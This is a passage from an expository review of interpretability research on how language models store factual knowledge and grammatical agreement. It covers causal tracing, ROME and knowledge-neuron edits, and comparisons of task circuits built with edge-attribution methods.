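Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues called this region the early site, although it lies in the middle layers. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also found a late site in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall a subject's properties and that attention later copies them to the end.

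Newer models don't all follow this pattern. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing with 100 facts per model. Llama-3.2-1B resembled GPT-2 XL, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects than MLPs.

The Qwen result is less certain than it seems. When Choe and colleagues held those attention layers at their corrupted values, the recovery barely shrank. They attributed this to a weakness in the test and then tried zeroing five layers at a time, which supported a larger role for attention. But zeroing is especially risky in this Qwen model because its internal values are extreme.

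### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, that location should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. They traced each fact, then edited it at various layers with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one MLP layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

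At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of -0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation, even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing.

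A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model accumulates at others. Tracing shows which internal states carry the information during a run, but not where changing the weights will change the answer.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch. They searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation directly from one chosen layer to another and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

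Recalling most facts required several layers, often not adjacent. An edit might therefore work by changing any necessary step, wherever the information originally comes from. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually larger and deeper in the model. The experiment forced the model to use these backups, so they don't show that it uses several sets at once in a normal run.

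Hase and colleagues' results also matter for newer attempts to locate facts through edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a fact and compares attribution graphs from before and after the edit to locate the knowledge involved. A difference between the graphs could reflect where the edit acted rather than where the model originally held the fact.

### Does recall depend on a grammatical prompt?

Most of these experiments used well-formed English prompts, but the prompts in multilingual tests of factual knowledge are often not well formed. The benchmark MLAMA inserts names into translated templates, so a Russian prompt about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses the masculine form of "was born". *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) compared such templates with translations of whole sentences. The table shows how often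 Llama-2-7B ranked the right answer above up to 50 wrong ones.

| Language | Template | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | not tested |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | not tested |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | not tested |
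| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | not tested |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | not tested |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so a wrong answer to a template didn't always mean that the model lacked the fact. But grammar explains only part of the improvement. Google Translate sometimes added helpful details, such as stating that a title belonged to a film. It also corrected mistranslations, such as the Czech template for "the capital of", which used the word for financial capital. Fixing that sentence raised accuracy on the relation from 52% to 89%. The largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have little inflection, and came mainly from better wording of the relation.

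The ChatGPT translations are a better test of grammar because ChatGPT had to keep the benchmark's versions of the names. The translations improved accuracy by 3.3 points in Russian, 3.6 in Czech and 0.4 in Ukrainian, but reduced it by 5.4 in Croatian. These results are only weak evidence that grammatical errors alone do much to block recall.

Grammar and factual recall are more clearly linked when the answer itself must be inflected. After "was born in", Russian requires "Stockholm" to take a case ending, so the model has to recall the right city and put its name in the right form. For relations that require such endings, Llama-2 ranked the inflected form of the right answer an average of 5.8 places above the plain form after Russian templates, and 8.6 places above it after Google's translations.

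## Can methods that locate and edit facts also edit grammar?

The knowledge-neuron score measures how much one MLP neuron contributes to the probability of a chosen word. That word can be a grammatical choice such as "these" or a factual answer such as "Dublin", so the score can be used to study grammar as well as facts. In 2024, Niu and colleagues tested the view that MLPs store knowledge by applying two tools that other researchers had built for facts, the knowledge-neuron search and ROME, to grammatical agreement.

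### Two number neurons in BERT

Niu and colleagues began with BLiMP sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the ungrammatical version has "that" instead of "those". BERT fills in blanks, so it can predict the determiner from the noun that follows. The sentences contain 283 determiner-noun pairs. The researchers put each pair into 1,000 sentence frames and looked for neurons that contributed to predicting the determiner in most of them. Dai and colleagues had done the same with different wordings of a fact.

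Out of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons, two stood out:

- Neuron 1094 in layer 9 appeared for every pairing with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that".
- Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and for none of the plural ones. (The paper's appendix gives 88% and 81%.)

A third neuron, in the last layer, appeared for 92% of the "this" pairings and 90% of the "that" pairings, but Niu and colleagues excluded it by hand because it also contributed strongly to 3% of the pairings with "these". The count of two neurons applies only to choosing a determiner. When BERT had to choose the noun instead, as in "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores", they listed roughly 30 neurons for singular nouns alone.

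They then set each number neuron to zero. Without the plural neuron, BERT gave lower probabilities to "these" and "those", and to plural words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". Most singular words became more likely, including "one", "every" and "sole". Words that go with either number changed little, so the edit hadn't caused general damage. Zeroing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect.

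The word "scattered" also became significantly less likely without the plural neuron. It is more common with plural nouns, but no rule requires one ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron follows word co-occurrence and not a grammatical rule. That doesn't quite follow, because the meaning of "scattered" makes it more likely when there are several of something, so even a neuron that represented plurality perfectly would help predict it.

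The changes in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. On the four sets of sentences where Niu and colleagues measured this, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, with the largest fall from 100% to 94.8%. If BERT had lost all information about number, it would have been guessing between two words and scored about 50%. So the neurons matter for number, but most of the information remains without them.

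Fact edits with the same method were unreliable too. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), whose results Niu and colleagues cite, tested how often editing knowledge neurons made the model give the new answer. The table shows the success rates on two standard collections of facts.

| Model | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 22.51% | 47.86% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 11.34% | 1.66% |

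### Tracing and editing agreement in GPT-2 XL

On average across facts, causal tracing in GPT-2 XL shows an early site, where MLPs matter most, and a late site, where attention matters most. Niu and colleagues didn't find this pattern when they traced grammatical agreement in the same model. For subject-verb agreement, attention had its largest effects around layer 25 of 48, and MLPs had theirs later, at layers 30 to 35.

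They argued that this isn't a difference between facts and grammar, since many individual facts don't show two clean sites either. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the MLPs matter at both sites. Averaged over many facts, the MLPs still have an effect at the late site, though a weaker one.

But the averages do differ, which is consistent with other studies. In Gemma 2B's agreement circuit, attention makes its main contribution before the MLPs do, while in factual recall the MLPs at the subject come first. This difference in order is evidence against a common mechanism, at least at the level of whole layers.

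Niu and colleagues also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked and carried over to "The authors near the dancers", but not to "The pilots near the taxi drivers", which the model still continued with "are". They gave examples of this but didn't report how often it happens.

This edit failed to change the model's grammar, because a model that had learned a new agreement rule would apply it to pilots as well as authors. But it worked as a fact edit should. An engineer who changes a model's answer for the capital of Canada doesn't want its answer for France to change. ROME ties its edit to one subject, so it changed something like a fact about "the authors" rather than a rule about all plural subjects.

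Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits to facts were narrow too. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but a dentist for "tooth pain". Across about 1,500 edits in total, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B each gave the new answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time. The edits succeeded much less often when the prompt reversed the relation or used a synonym.

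### From a common method to a common mechanism

The argument that grammar and facts share a mechanism has four steps:

1. The same search locates neurons for agreement and for facts.
2. Both kinds of neuron are localised to a similar degree and lie in the same layers.
3. Edits to both work about equally well.
4. If the same methods work equally well on two abilities, one mechanism probably underlies both.

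Niu and colleagues concluded only that the two abilities "may" follow the same mechanism, but each step of their argument is weaker than it first appears.

The search is almost guaranteed to return something, because its first threshold is relative to the highest score, however low, and researchers adjust the second until a few neurons remain. MLP neurons also have many different functions. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a neuron in GPT-2 Large that produces "an" or "a", neurons specific to one language, and neurons linked to unsafe content. Finding neurons for agreement shows that MLPs contribute to agreement, which would be true under almost any theory.

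On the second step, Niu and colleagues introduced a useful measure of localisation. For each of $n$ prompts, they took the full pattern of neuron scores, scaled it to length 1 and stacked the patterns into a matrix. With $\sigma_1$ as the matrix's largest singular value, the measure is

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

It equals 1 if every prompt has the same pattern and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. They also counted the neurons that passed the search's starting thresholds. The table gives the range of both measures across sets of agreement sentences and across 34 factual relations.

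| Model | Agreement: $R_1^2$ | Facts: $R_1^2$ | Agreement: neurons | Facts: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 | 1.9–9.8 | 0.2–29.0 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.1–1.3 | 1.5–42.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 | 3.4–4.9 | 0.04–18.1 |

In BERT and LLaMA-2, agreement falls within the range for facts, but that range is so wide that most results probably would. In GPT-2, every agreement set has lower values than every factual relation on both measures. This may be partly because of the task. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it has to predict the noun from the determiner, and the answers are hundreds of nouns instead of four determiners. Still, the claim of similar localisation rests mainly on BERT.

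The similarity in layers is also weak evidence. In BERT, both kinds of neuron were mostly in the top layers, which contradicts the older view that grammar is handled in lower layers than meaning. But because the search measures neurons at the blank, it tends to find those that directly raise the answer's probability, and these should be in the top layers for almost any task.

The third step compares experiments that measured different things. The agreement experiment removed a signal from BERT and checked whether the model's preference between two words flipped. The fact edits were meant to install a particular new answer in T5-XL and GPT-J. Success rates of 5% on one and 11% on the other therefore don't mean that the method works equally well on both.

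Even if the first three steps held, the fourth wouldn't follow. ROME can change a model's output for many kinds of prompt, because MLPs affect the output for all of them. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, for example, and it would be odd to infer from a successful edit that moral judgements and capital cities share a mechanism. Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit doesn't even show where a model stores a single fact, so it can't show that a fact and a grammatical rule work in the same way.

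### Do the same neurons serve both?

A more direct test would be to zero BERT's plural neuron and check whether the model can still name the capital of Ireland. Niu and colleagues didn't show that their number neurons carry any facts. Dai and colleagues listed nine knowledge neurons for three facts in the same version of BERT, including the one about Ireland's capital, and neither number neuron is among them. Nine neurons are too few to show whether grammar and facts share neurons, but the list gives no evidence that they do.

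GPT-2 provides better evidence that some neurons appear in both searches. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) scored neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Four of the eight are also on Niu and colleagues' agreement lists for the same model, with neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 listed for "himself" and neuron 2173 for singular verbs. The layer has 3,072 neurons, so four matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

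These neurons don't seem to hold facts, though. When Balogh zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt, the right answer became more likely for 17 of the 20 prompts, with an average rise of 8 percentage points across all 20. The three neurons on the "himself" list push the output towards common function words such as "the", "in" and "and". That would explain the overlap, since "himself" is also a function word, and a general push towards such words could make it more likely and "Paris" less likely. On this reading, the shared neurons promote function words in both tasks rather than handling agreement or recall.

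Balogh concluded that knowledge neurons direct the flow of information and don't store it. The experiment is weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues than that conclusion suggests. Zeroing neurons with high scores should make the answer less likely, so Balogh's ranking probably included neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues would have discarded. The experiment also tested only the last layer of a very small model, where the model is unlikely to look up a fact.

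### Knowledge or patterns of expression?

Niu and colleagues concluded that grammar and facts share a mechanism, but their main claim was that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge of either kind. In their view, these patterns influence the words a model produces, and people can often describe them in linguistic terms, but they don't correspond to grammatical rules or facts. They argued that the final output depends on the rest of the model, so researchers should study whole circuits, including attention.

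One of their results for LLaMA-2 fits this description well. Neuron 5279 in layer 30 appears in their lists for both singular nouns and plural verbs. A neuron that represented grammatical number should not be on both lists. But English singular nouns and plural verbs usually lack a final "-s" ("store", "clean"), so the neuron may favour words without that ending. Zeroing neurons had weaker effects in LLaMA-2 than in the smaller models, which Niu and colleagues attributed to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

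Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues expected a model that knows a fact to draw its obvious consequences, such as inferring "Rome is the capital of Canada" from "the capital of Canada is Rome". By that standard, a single association isn't knowledge, even if it reliably produces the right word. Someone who only wants to find the source of the association between "Ireland" and "Dublin" can accept all of their results and still look for that source in the MLPs.

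### The defence of knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues filtered their results because they expected their score to pick up grammatical neurons, so finding that it also works for grammar is not in itself an objection. But the filter keeps neurons for whatever the prompts have in common, which was a fact in Dai and colleagues' experiment and a plural noun in Niu and colleagues'.

Dai and colleagues' better evidence is that the neurons are selective. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web text that mentioned a fact's subject and its answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on text that mentioned only the subject. They also rewrote the output weights of about four neurons per fact to replace the old answer with a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. Separately, they erased 20 neurons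 associated with a relation such as place of birth. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on prompts about the erased relation, and by 1% to 10% on prompts about other relations.

Redundancy could explain why switching off a few neurons so rarely changes an answer. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons in which zeroing either one has little effect but zeroing both makes the answer much less likely. If such backups are common, a weak effect from zeroing one neuron doesn't show that it stores nothing. The same applies to grammar, since BERT may also have backups for its plural neuron.

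Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, responded to Niu and colleagues. They accepted that the original theory was too simple and tried to repair it. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then calculated the share of distinct neurons that appeared for more than one wording. If two wordings each had four neurons and shared one, the score would be 1/7, or about 0.14.

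In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts scored below the researchers' threshold for consistency under all three search methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. LLaMA3-8b's inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, and even its consistent ones averaged less than 0.2, so most of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure almost never carried over to other wordings (a score of 0.04 out of 1). When they erased the neurons for all the wordings together, it carried over more often (0.40), but perplexity on ordinary text roughly doubled. Erasing neurons that scored highly and consistently across wordings was a better compromise. The erasure carried over somewhat less often (0.30), but perplexity rose by only 9%.

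Chen and colleagues proposed that knowledge neurons are specific to a query's wording and that attention selects which ones become active. In support, they found that reducing the strongest attention scores for one query made its knowledge neurons much less active but barely affected those for other wordings.

This keeps knowledge neurons as a unit of study but drops much of what made them interesting. A neuron that contributes to "Beijing" after one phrasing of a question but not another is close to what Niu and colleagues meant by a pattern of expression. Both sides also agree that attention is essential, so they now disagree mostly about whether research should still start with neurons.

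Later research on larger models has mostly looked at facts or grammar alone. Kryvosheieva and colleagues located agreement units in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they used a different method and did not test facts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters for neurons tied to one of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, rather than to a single fact. Switching off more of a relation's neurons made the model fail on more of that relation's facts, and the neurons also worked across languages. These neurons resemble BERT's plural neuron more than a record of one fact, because they also affect a whole class of prompts.

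## Do the circuits for grammar and for facts overlap?

Niu and colleagues argued that researchers should study whole circuits, including attention, instead of MLP neurons alone. Hanna and colleagues did this for grammar and facts in the same models, and their tasks included the keys prompt and the France prompt. Their study, published in final form in March 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison of the two abilities.

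### How to find a circuit

A circuit search treats the model as a network of nodes and edges. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the input and the final logits. Since every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, each has an edge to every later one. For agreement, the search goes like this:

1. Pair each clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted prompt of the same length that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet".
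2. For every edge, estimate how much the model's preference for plural verbs would change if that edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Rank the edges by the size of this effect, whether it helps or hurts, and find the smallest number of top edges that recovers 85% of the model's performance while all other edges carry corrupted values.

Patching every edge in turn would be very slow. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and by the same count Llama-3 8B has about 1.6 million. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore developed an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

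$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v M\Big(s' + \frac{k}{K}(s - s')\Big)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $M$ is the task score, and $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive that score is to the input of $v$. The embeddings of the two prompts are $s$ and $s'$. An older method measured sensitivity only on the clean prompt, which fails when the model predicts "are" so strongly that small changes have no effect, even though switching to "key" would reverse the answer. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several blends of the two prompts, usually five.

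Because of the term $z'_u - z_u$, a circuit includes edges only from components whose output differs between the two paired prompts. A head with the same output after "keys" as after "key" scores zero, so its edges are left out. The France prompt is paired with the one about Italy, so a component that responds only to "whose capital" is left out too. A circuit therefore contains the processing that distinguishes one answer from the other, but it can omit basic processing that grammar and facts share.

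### Two ways to compare circuits

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two circuits overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in at least one of them}}$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, they have 180 distinct edges between them, so their IoU is 20/180, or 0.11. If the model has 10,000 edges and each circuit is a random 1% of them, the circuits share one edge on average, and the IoU is about 0.005.

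The other measure is faithfulness, which compares the circuit's score with the scores of the whole model:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

The whole model scores $m$ on the clean prompt and $m_\emptyset$ on the corrupted one. Its score on the clean prompt is $m_C$ when only the circuit's edges carry clean values. Suppose the model's preference for plural verbs is 0.6 after "keys" and -0.4 after "key". A circuit that scores 0.45 then has a faithfulness of 0.85, which is just enough to pass.

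Cross-task faithfulness uses the same formula with another task's circuit. If the edges for the France prompt bring the score on the keys prompt to -0.38, their faithfulness is 0.02, so they are almost useless for agreement. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out edges that lower the score, and it is negative when the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model.

Cross-task faithfulness is a better guide to shared function than IoU, because IoU counts every edge equally, while faithfulness depends mostly on the edges with the largest effects.

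### Most tasks share few edges

Hanna and colleagues studied Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B and a 7B Qwen model, which were about as large as their search method could handle. They used 500 examples for each of ten main tasks and added the reverse of the capitals task. The table shows each circuit's average size as a share of the model's edges.

| Group | Task | Example and expected answer | Circuit size |
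|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet (are) | 0.71% |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that (she) | 0.40% |
| Formal | "Never" or "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has (never) | 2.24% |
| Formal | Category words | Roses are a type of (flower) | 4.75% |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | There was one trult. Now there are two (trults) | 2.08% |
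| Functional | Recipient of a gift | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave water to (Bob) | 3.24% |
| Functional | Contents of boxes | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the (apple) | 4.54% |
| Functional | Colours of objects | I see an orange textbook. What colour is it? (orange) | 3.00% |
| Functional | Later year | The war lasted from 1842 to 18 (43 or more) | 1.05% |
| Functional | Country to capital | France, whose capital, (Paris) | 0.99% |
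| Functional | Capital to country | The reverse of the task above | 1.78% |

If the models had a separate grammar module, formal circuits would overlap a lot with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. The median IoU between formal and functional circuits was 0.11, which is close to the second prediction, but it was only 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between two functional ones. Low overlap between grammar and other abilities is weak evidence for a grammar module, because most pairs of tasks have low overlap.

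An IoU of 0.11 is still well above chance. Real circuits form connected paths from the input to the output, and a few edges at each node tend to dominate, so edges drawn uniformly at random are too weak a baseline. Hanna and colleagues therefore built dummy circuits with similar properties, most of which had an IoU below 0.02 with the real ones.

IoUs are also well below 1 even for similar tasks. The two capitals tasks, which are nearly the same, had an IoU of 0.43. Three versions of the later-year task, about wars, prices and plain number sequences, had IoUs of 0.25 to 0.31 in Llama-3 8B. So an IoU of 0.15 could reflect a fair amount of shared machinery.

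Differences in circuit size also lower the median IoU for formal tasks. The IoU of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. The average sizes imply a maximum of about 0.08 for pronouns and category words, and about 0.15 for agreement and category words. No pair of functional tasks has a maximum below 0.2, so the formal circuits may be more alike than their median suggests.

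Hanna and colleagues also measured recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another contains. Recall doesn't have this ceiling when the small circuit is the target. Most other circuits, including functional ones, contained much of the small agreement and pronoun circuits. But recall has the opposite bias, because large circuits tend to contain more of any other circuit's edges, and the pattern mostly followed circuit size.

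The researchers tested whether the functional circuits overlap with the formal (grammar) circuits only because the functional prompts are English sentences. They rewrote the functional tasks for Llama-3 8B with almost no sentence structure. The France prompt became "The Netherlands: Amsterdam:: France:", and the later-year prompt became "1842 < 18". Overlap with the formal circuits stayed low but didn't disappear. The circuits for simple sums such as "25 + 3 =" and for repeating random tokens had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

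### The MLP backbone

Some of this overlap is common to every task. Every circuit includes all of its model's MLPs, and 69% of the edges that all circuits contain run from one MLP to another, even though only 496 of the about 1.6 million edges in Llama-3 8B connect two MLPs. The shared edges span the full depth of the model, so they aren't just an early stage that assembles tokens into words. Hanna and colleagues call these shared parts an "MLP backbone".

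The backbone is limited evidence of sharing because these circuits include or exclude each MLP as a whole. An MLP in both circuits counts as shared even if agreement and factual recall depend on different neurons within it.

When Hanna and colleagues excluded the shared network, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU across all tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They still concluded that the shared network drives most of the overlap. The two findings can be consistent because IoU is a ratio. For example, if two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 become circuits of 50 edges that share 9, the IoU falls from 0.11 to 0.10 even though more than half of the shared edges are gone.

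In that example, however, each circuit also loses 39 edges that the other didn't have, which couldn't happen if the researchers had removed only the edges common to all circuits. Removing only those edges also couldn't halve the larger circuits, because the common edges can't outnumber the edges in the smallest circuit, which has 0.40% of the model's edges, while the largest has 4.75%. The researchers probably removed a wider set of connections around the MLPs. If so, the remaining parts of the circuits overlap about as little as the whole circuits did.

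### When two tasks reuse the same heads

Circuits for different tasks can overlap heavily. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that look quite different. In one, the model names the person who receives a gift. In the other, it gives the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 attention heads that were most important for either task, 25 were important for both (an IoU of 0.78).

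In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover heads" near the end of the model copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The tasks differ mainly in how the model chooses the word to copy. In the gift task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, other heads direct the mover heads towards the object in the question.

The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was too noisy to help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four attention heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the gift circuit, and accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads changed as expected from the gift circuit. This is strong evidence that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, which can't be established just by counting them.

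But both tasks involve copying a word from the prompt, and neither requires the model to recall a fact or choose a verb form. Merullo and colleagues also note that in GPT-2 Small, the later-year task shares essentially no heads with the gift task. So models reuse heads, but perhaps only for tasks that share a step. Agreement and recall both require attention to bring information forward from an earlier noun, so some reuse between them is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

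The 0.78 figure also depends on counting heads. Hanna and colleagues counted edges in their five models and found an average IoU of 0.27 between the gift, colour and box tasks. That was high by their standards, but edges can overlap less than heads because two tasks can use the same head and connect it to different parts of the model.

### Running one task's circuit on another

Cross-task faithfulness gives more support for a division between formal and functional abilities. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran on another formal task, and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran on another functional task. When a circuit ran on a task from the other group, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

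These numbers are low even within a group. A typical formal circuit recovered about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. The overall pattern is better evidence. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits did well on them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster, and all the functional tasks except the two on capitals fell into another. Grouping by IoU had mixed formal and functional tasks, putting the later-year task with agreement and the category-word task with the functional tasks.

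The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole heads and MLPs, or from single coordinates of their outputs. But these circuits were much larger, making up between an eighth and two-fifths of the model. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of the edges but 33% of the heads and MLPs. IoU means little at that size, because random sets as large as the agreement and country-to-capital circuits would have an IoU of about 0.14.

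Two circuits can share few edges and still perform well on each other's tasks. The two capitals circuits had an IoU of 0.43 but nearly perfect cross-task faithfulness. The later-year circuit had very little overlap with the circuit for "1842 < 18", yet each did well on the other's task. This is probably because a few edges in each circuit account for most of its performance. Two circuits can share those edges and differ in the many others, which have small effects.

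Hanna and colleagues interpret the formal results as evidence of a loose collection of mechanisms, in which several combinations of components can solve a given formal task and no single one is always necessary. They connect this to degeneracy in the brain, where different neural circuits can produce the same behaviour. Other research has shown that when part of a circuit stops working, components that had seemed unimportant sometimes take over.

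Measurement error could also explain some of the pattern. EAP-IG ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects, and small errors can change which edges fall in the tail. If nearly identical tasks only reach an IoU of 0.25 to 0.5, low overlap between formal circuits doesn't necessarily mean that the model has several real alternatives. The main results still held when the researchers required circuits to recover 90% of performance instead of 85%.

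Cross-task faithfulness is also biased. A circuit can score well partly because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer, so a high score doesn't prove that two circuits fully match.

### One kind of fact

All the evidence about factual recall in this study comes from capital cities. Geography may be a special case, and the study doesn't show whether models use the same circuit to recall a person's birthplace or a company's chief executive. The models also got the capital right at least 93% of the time, so the findings about the circuit apply to recall of very familiar facts.

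The medians across groups mostly reflect other abilities. Five formal and six functional tasks make 30 pairs, of which only 10 involve capitals and only two compare capitals with subject-verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues published the results for individual pairs as coloured heatmaps without numbers, so there is no exact figure for how well the keys circuit performs on the France prompt.

In the edge-level clusters based on faithfulness, the two capitals tasks form their own pair, which fits a separation between facts and grammar. But those tasks are also separate from the colour, box and later-year tasks, so the result doesn't support a single functional system that includes factual recall.

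Hanna and colleagues class the category-word task as formal because they count the link between "roses" and "flower" as word meaning, but they acknowledge that some researchers would call it world knowledge. The task clusters with functional tasks by IoU and with formal tasks by faithfulness. If it does test knowledge, then the cluster that looks like grammar by faithfulness also contains some knowledge.

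### Grammar compared with arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used the same search method with tighter controls. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models on ten tasks. Several of the tasks used the same arithmetic expressions, so the researchers could separate the ability a task requires from the symbols in its prompt.

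Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words. The circuits for calculating an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out in words were less similar, even though the expressions were the same. The circuits therefore depended more on the ability required than on the symbols used. They concluded that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate.

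Unlike Hanna and colleagues, they published the numbers for individual pairs of tasks. The table shows faithfulness for circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges.

| Model | Agreement circuit on pronouns | Agreement circuit on category words | Agreement circuit on sums | Sums circuit on sums | Sums circuit on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 | -0.01 |
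| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.61 | -0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.41 | -0.14 |

The last column supports their conclusion, except in Llama. The transfer from agreement to sums supports it less. In every model except Gemma, the agreement circuit recovered at least 40% as much performance on sums as the sums circuit did. The agreement circuit did about as well on sums as on category words, which the researchers classed as linguistic.

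Circuit size may explain part of this. In Hanna and colleagues' models, agreement needed only 0.71% of edges on average, so a circuit with 2.5% of edges probably includes many that agreement doesn't need, and some of those might be useful for almost any task. When Kisako and colleagues kept only enough edges to recover 85% of each task in Qwen3-8B, transfer between tasks generally fell, and language and arithmetic separated more clearly.

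One of their linguistic tasks doesn't fit the division. The model had to give the head word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". In all five models, the circuit for this task did better at spelling out arithmetic expressions than at agreement (0.47 versus -0.03 in Qwen3-8B). In both the head-word and spelling tasks, the model has to process a quoted string ("The spelled-out form of ... is"), while in the agreement task it only has to continue a sentence. The form of the request may therefore matter as well as the subject.

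Kisako and colleagues also warn that a low IoU doesn't prove independence. A small set of edges may play a large part in several tasks, perhaps by routing information, and IoU gives those edges no extra weight. The same applies to grammar and facts. If a single head carried both plurality and the identity of a country, it would hardly change the IoU, but damaging it could harm both abilities.

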